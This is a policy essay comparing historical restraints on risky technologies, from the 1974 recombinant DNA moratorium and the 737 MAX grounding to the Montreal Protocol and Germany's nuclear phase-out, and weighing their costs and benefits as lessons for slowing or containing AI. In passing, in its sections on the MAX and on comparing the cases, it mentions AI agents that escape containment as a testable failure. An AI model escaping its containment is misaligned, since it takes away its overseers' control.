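In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They could not estimate how likely this was because hardly anyone had done the experiments. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend the work until they had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

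About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments under safety rules. Riskier experiments required stricter containment, and for some, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The conference led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The NIH made them a condition of its grants, then began to relax them within three years as experiments produced no sign of the feared microbes.

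The moratorium delayed biologists by about seven months, when no company sold a product made with the technique. Nobody knows whether it prevented anything. According to the history of science magazine Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that it had been right at the time, but that if he had to do it over again, "I don't know what I would answer."

Forty years later, a similar fear led to a much more limited pause. In 2011 two laboratories made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

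Experts disagreed enormously about the danger. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. If the 11 projects that stayed on hold had each run for three years at the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, their combined chance of starting a pandemic would have been about 0.3% to 3%. If the pandemic cost $16 trillion, as Cutler and Summers estimated for Covid-19, avoiding even the lower risk would be worth about $50 billion, but on Fouchier's estimate the pause was worth practically nothing.

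The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky projects individually. If the review did not make the resumed projects safer, the pause only postponed their risk. The pause applied only to federal funding, so foreign and privately funded laboratories could continue their work. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 the White House ordered another pause.

Regulators had far better evidence when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people after its software, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, and regulators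 around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA lifted its order after 20 months, once Boeing had made the software compare two sensors. The agency also required new pilot training.

Boeing estimated that the grounding of the MAX cost it about $20 billion. The plane had crashed twice in its first 22 months of service. At that rate, it would have crashed nearly twice more during the 20 months it was grounded, killing about 315 people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so preventing these deaths was worth $4.5 billion. Preventing all 15 crashes that the FAA estimated would happen without a redesign would save about 2,600 lives, worth $37 billion. By this rough calculation, the grounding alone cost more than it saved, and most of the benefit came from the redesign.

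The effects of grounding the Boeing 737 MAX are hard to separate from those of repairing it. Boeing began a software fix after the first crash but had not delivered it by the second, and engineers found further faults while the aircraft were grounded. Much of the $20 billion that the grounding cost Boeing was compensation to airlines, which moved money from one company to another. The closest equivalent for AI would be halting a company's tests of autonomous agents until it had repaired its containment.

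### Drug licensing after thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a new drug works, and to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Under the previous law, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA did not object in time. The proposed federal testing framework for AI resembles that older law, because it would let a developer release a model if the testing office missed its deadline.

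Yet the older law had kept thalidomide off the American market, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more safety data. The disaster was therefore a good argument for careful safety reviews, but a weaker one for requiring proof that drugs work.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known assessment of the 1962 law. He compared the number of new drugs before and after it, and used what patients had paid for earlier drugs to estimate the value of those the law had prevented. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law halved the number of new drugs introduced each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing how often ineffective drugs reached the market. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

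The number of new drugs certainly fell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 and 17 a year in 1965–70. The cause is less certain. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide probably made doctors and manufacturers more cautious regardless of the law. In Peltzman's data, however, new compounds fell abruptly from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 a year in 1963–66, which is hard to explain by a gradual shortage of easy discoveries.

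Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, questioned his analysis in the journal that had published it. A comparison of a few ordinary years also misses rare disasters. The net cost he estimated adds up to $3–4 billion over a decade, so the law would break even if it prevented one drug disaster of that size every ten years. Most policymakers gave such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an essay on the Cato Institute's website, and Congress kept the law.

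### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Scientists had suggested in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. Nobody could reliably estimate the probability of this harm, and an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

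American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, before the harm from CFCs was certain. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays, at little cost, since manufacturers had other propellants. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and use of CFCs. They enforced it through national laws and restrictions on trade with countries that had not joined, and later added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

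The original Montreal Protocol was too weak. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, estimates that it would have prevented 1.0 million skin cancer deaths among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, but still allowed runaway ozone depletion. Later amendments raised the estimate to 2.3 million. The treaty is still in force, and the ozone layer should recover by 2066, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

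Environment Canada's *Le bon choix au bon moment* (1997) gives a fuller comparison of global costs and benefits from 1987 to 2060. The study behind it put the cost of replacing the chemicals at $235 billion and the financial benefits at $459 billion, made up of $238 billion for fisheries, $191 billion for farming and $30 billion for building materials. It also estimated that the treaty would prevent 333,500 skin cancer deaths, but placed no dollar value on them. Some substitutes were cheaper than the original chemicals; new aerosol propellants, for example, cut raw material costs by up to 80%.

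Fisheries account for more than half of the financial benefit, and that figure rests on preliminary American data. Even without it, the treaty passes a cost-benefit test if prevented deaths are counted. Suppose each is valued at $7 million, about half today's official US value to allow for inflation. At the study's 5% discount rate, preventing those deaths around 2050 would have been worth nearly $200 billion in 1997. Adding the benefits to farming and building materials brings the total to about $400 billion.

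The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* objects that the threat was less serious than scientists first said, that the costs were substantial and that compliance was inconsistent. The last two points are partly right. A cost of $235 billion is large, smugglers sold banned CFCs in the 1990s, and scientists found evidence of illegal production in China in 2018. But they found it by measuring the gas in the air, and AI inspectors have no equivalent way to detect violations.

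### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The official reactor safety study of 1975 had estimated one core melt in about 20,000 years of reactor operation, and American power reactors had run for far fewer years than that in total. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on public health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then required better control rooms, training and emergency plans.

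No American commercial reactor has melted its core since, although nobody knows how much the new rules contributed. The rules also made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Orders had collapsed before the accident, however, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, so the rules cannot explain the industry's whole decline. The economist Edson Severnini found a less visible harm. When safety concerns closed two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley in the 1980s, coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, and babies in the most polluted areas weighed less at birth.

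Germany repeated that substitution on a far larger scale. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government immediately closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set a timetable for the rest, the last of which shut in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used a machine learning model trained on hourly power plant data to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced from 2011 to 2017 if the reactors had stayed open.

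Nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would otherwise have been. Hard coal replaced just over half of that, and imports and other fossil fuels replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the reduction in accident risk and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion.

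They also calculated that the phase-out would be worth its cost only if, without it, Germany had at least a 33% chance of a Fukushima-scale accident over 21 years. They cite an estimate of a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its proportional share of that risk would be roughly a 0.4% to 1% chance over 21 years.

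The size of the cost is less certain than the conclusion. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, put the cost of deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. The journal version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Even at €3 billion, the break-even probability would be about 9%.

Later estimates of the deaths differ more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) attributes 5,800 deaths to the closures, while the campaign group WePlanet (2026) attributes 24,000. WePlanet's figure is probably too high, because it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, a much higher share than Jarvis and colleagues found. Delucchi, an outside researcher, told Grist in *The cost of Germany going off nuclear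 power* that the more important question is how large a role nuclear power should eventually play as countries abandon fossil fuels. A country that closes its reactors after replacing its coal plants would avoid most of the harm that Germany's closures caused.

Even so, 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Slowing AI could cause similarly hidden harm, since nobody can identify the patient whom a delayed drug would have saved.

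### Genetically modified crops

From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Several member states refused to support approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were ready, though no law required the halt. Mad cow disease had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Critics of the crops feared allergies, damage to wildlife and the spread of modified genes to other plants, but European governments gave no probability for these harms.

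The US government claimed that the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops cost American farmers about $300 million a year in lost maize exports. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, without deciding whether the crops were safe. The halt makes little difference to what European farmers plant now, because their countries have remained so reluctant that only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially there. The benefit of the halt is unknown, but Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) point out in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that reviews have found no harm to human health from modified crops.

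Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children every year. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, and estimate that the country lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay.

They also ask how much harm the government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Using the option-value approach of Arrow and Fisher, they calculate a threshold of

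G* = V × [μ + (1 − q)h] / (μ + h).

V is the net benefit of introducing the rice immediately, $2.76 billion on pessimistic assumptions, and μ is a discount rate of about 3%. If there is a 10% chance each year (h) that the uncertainty ends and a 50% chance (q) that the fear proves unfounded, the threshold is $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years. A government that feared a loss smaller than this should have approved the rice.

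The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute the starting date. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016) reports their finding that breeders in the Philippines, where the leading research took place, were still struggling in 2016 to match the yields of ordinary varieties and had not yet applied for approval. Activists had destroyed one of many test plots. Stone and Glover later called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to the university's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

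This is a serious challenge, because the 1.4 million years all fall between 2002 and 2012. If the rice could not have been ready by 2012, regulation caused none of that loss. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation also slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the genes separately, so breeders had to cross one version into local varieties instead of testing many versions in parallel. That may explain part of the delay, but the 1.4 million figure is best read as the loss if regulation caused the whole delay.

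Regulation has clearly caused delay more recently. The Philippines approved commercial planting in July 2021, and a court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the government's rice research institute. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision that December. The EU's halt did not directly cause any of this, since India and the Philippines made their own decisions.

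### Comparing the cases

| Restraint | Length | Enforcement | Evidence of danger when it began | Estimated benefit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months, then safety rules | Scientists themselves, then grant conditions | Plausible fear, no probability | Unknown | Small |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 3 years | Federal grants | Estimates from 0.1% per laboratory per year to almost zero | Unknown | 11 projects on hold |
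| Grounding of the 737 MAX | 20 months in the US | Aviation regulators | Two crashes, 346 deaths | About 315 lives during the halt; up to 2,600 from the redesign | About $20 billion to Boeing |
| US drug law | Since 1962 | FDA approval before sale | About 10,000 children harmed | Unknown for rare disasters | $300–400 million a year net, disputed |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1987 | National laws and trade restrictions | A chemical theory, then the ozone hole | $459 billion and 333,500 lives | $235 billion |
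| US nuclear rules after Three Mile Island | One-year licensing pause, then lasting rules | NRC licences | One partial meltdown | No core meltdown since | Dearer reactors, more coal pollution |
| German nuclear phase-out | 2011 to 2023 | Statute | Accident abroad; roughly 0.4–1% chance at home over 21 years | $0.2 billion a year | €3–8 billion a year |
| EU halt on modified crops | 5½ years | Member states withheld approval | No probability | Unknown | About $300 million a year in US exports, by the US government's count |

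The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success, and the grounding of the MAX is a strong second. The Asilomar rules also worked well, in that research resumed quickly and safely, even if the original danger was imaginary. Few organisations had to comply in any of these cases. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, Boeing alone made the MAX, and only a small community of biologists could do the early DNA experiments.

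Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models for now, but that will change as algorithms improve and developers publish more model weights. AI companies also have far more at stake than the biologists of 1974, who had no customers or lenders waiting for their results.

The effects of these restraints also depended on the available substitutes. Spray cans worked with other gases, and airlines could fly other aircraft, though at some expense. Germany replaced nuclear power with coal, which killed more people than the reactors were likely to. During an AI slowdown, people could still use existing models, which would be a good substitute except for problems that need better ones. If customers turned instead to unmonitored foreign models, the slowdown would repeat Germany's mistake of adopting a more dangerous substitute.

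The MAX could return when it met a technical standard, and the biologists could resume an experiment when they had the right containment. The gain-of-function pause had no comparable test, and the argument continued after it ended. For AI, tests exist for particular failures, such as agents that escape, but not for whether a much more capable model is safe or society is ready for it. The precedents therefore support a pause tied to a particular failure more than a general slowdown.

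Sunstein adds self-interest as a condition. The United States had so much to lose from ozone depletion that it would have benefited from cutting its own CFCs even if no other country had followed. By contrast, prominent analyses suggested that complying with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change would cost the United States more than it would gain, and the country never ratified the treaty.

Containment rules for AI agents are more like the Montreal Protocol, because they benefit a country whatever its rivals do. A long slowdown depends on China's participation, which makes it more like the Kyoto Protocol.

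The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and became stricter as evidence accumulated and substitutes improved. Legislators could likewise start with reporting duties for AI and tighten them if near misses become more frequent. Gradual tightening worked for ozone because the damage built up over decades, but the danger from AI could grow faster than a legislature can amend a law.

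### The worry about precedent

If moderate, disputed evidence is enough to restrain AI, opponents of any new technology could demand similar restraints. They can always describe a disaster and find an expert who gives it a 1% chance. This worry is reasonable, because critics of Golden Rice never had to show that it was dangerous.

Wesseler and Zilberman's formula shows why delay is so easy to defend when an answer seems close. In their example, a government that expects to wait ten years on average for an answer must fear at least $1.7 billion of harm to justify delay. If it expects an answer within a year, $1.4 billion is enough, because it expects to lose less by waiting. Opponents of a technology therefore gain by raising new doubts just before a decision. AI is especially open to this tactic, since a new model and new test results are always a few months away.

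The argument from lesser disasters offers some protection against bad restrictions, because it requires a restriction's expected benefit to exceed its cost. If a restriction on a crop costs $199 million a year and halves a 1% yearly risk, the feared disaster would have to cost about $40 billion for the restriction to break even. Opponents of Golden Rice have not made a credible case for a loss that large. Germany's nuclear phase-out fails the same test by a wide margin. AI reporting and containment rules pass it under fairly modest assumptions, but a slowdown passes only if Covid-scale disasters are fairly likely.

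But politicians don't have to follow the test. Germany's phase-out failed it and still had the support of four-fifths of the public. The renewal rule suggested above for AI pauses would reduce the danger if legislators applied it to every restriction. They should also demand stronger evidence for more burdensome measures, so that a law requiring incident reports does not become a precedent for stopping research.

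A precedent against acting on incomplete evidence has dangers too. It would have ruled out the aerosol ban of 1978, which came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. American law already restricts every new medicine and aircraft until its maker shows that it is safe, even without evidence that the product is dangerous. Congress has not required licences for most other inventions, despite sixty years of drug licensing. Wesseler and Zilberman also observe that a new technology has a better chance when powerful groups point out the risk of going without it. Mainly scientists defended Golden Rice, while some of the richest companies in the world defend AI.

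### What the cases leave out

These seven cases are a small and uneven sample. All are famous, so the sample favours restraints that succeeded dramatically, failed expensively or caused a long argument, and it leaves out those that worked quietly or were only a minor nuisance. It also leaves out technologies that nobody restrained for long enough, such as leaded petrol. American companies suspended sales of it in 1925 after workers died from lead poisoning, then resumed in 1926 when an official committee found no good reason for a ban. Lead from petrol then damaged children's health for decades. Restraint would look better if the sample included leaded petrol, and worse if it included a harmless invention that regulators delayed.

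Successful restraints are also hard to identify, because the disasters they prevent never happen. Nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism in the 50 years since the NIH issued its guidelines. That could be because the danger never existed or because containment prevented a disaster. The record doesn't establish that the remaining risk is low either, because 50 years without an event rule out only yearly risks above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

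To estimate what a restraint achieved, researchers have to assume what would have happened without it, and that assumption can determine the result. According to the catalogue entry for *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997*, Environment Canada's study assumed that without controls the use of ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept growing at its historical rate. But American consumers had already cut back on spray cans before the government acted, so some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway. The EPA credits the Montreal Protocol with preventing 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. That is about seven times the Canadian study's figure for the whole world, largely because the EPA counts people born as late as 2100.

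The German estimate is more reliable on costs because researchers could measure what the coal plants burned. The estimated benefit still depends on the probability of an accident that did not happen. Any later study of an AI slowdown would have the same imbalance. Companies could count their lost sales within a year, but an epidemic or botnet that the slowdown might have prevented would never appear in the data. Patients who died waiting for a better drug would be almost as hard to count.
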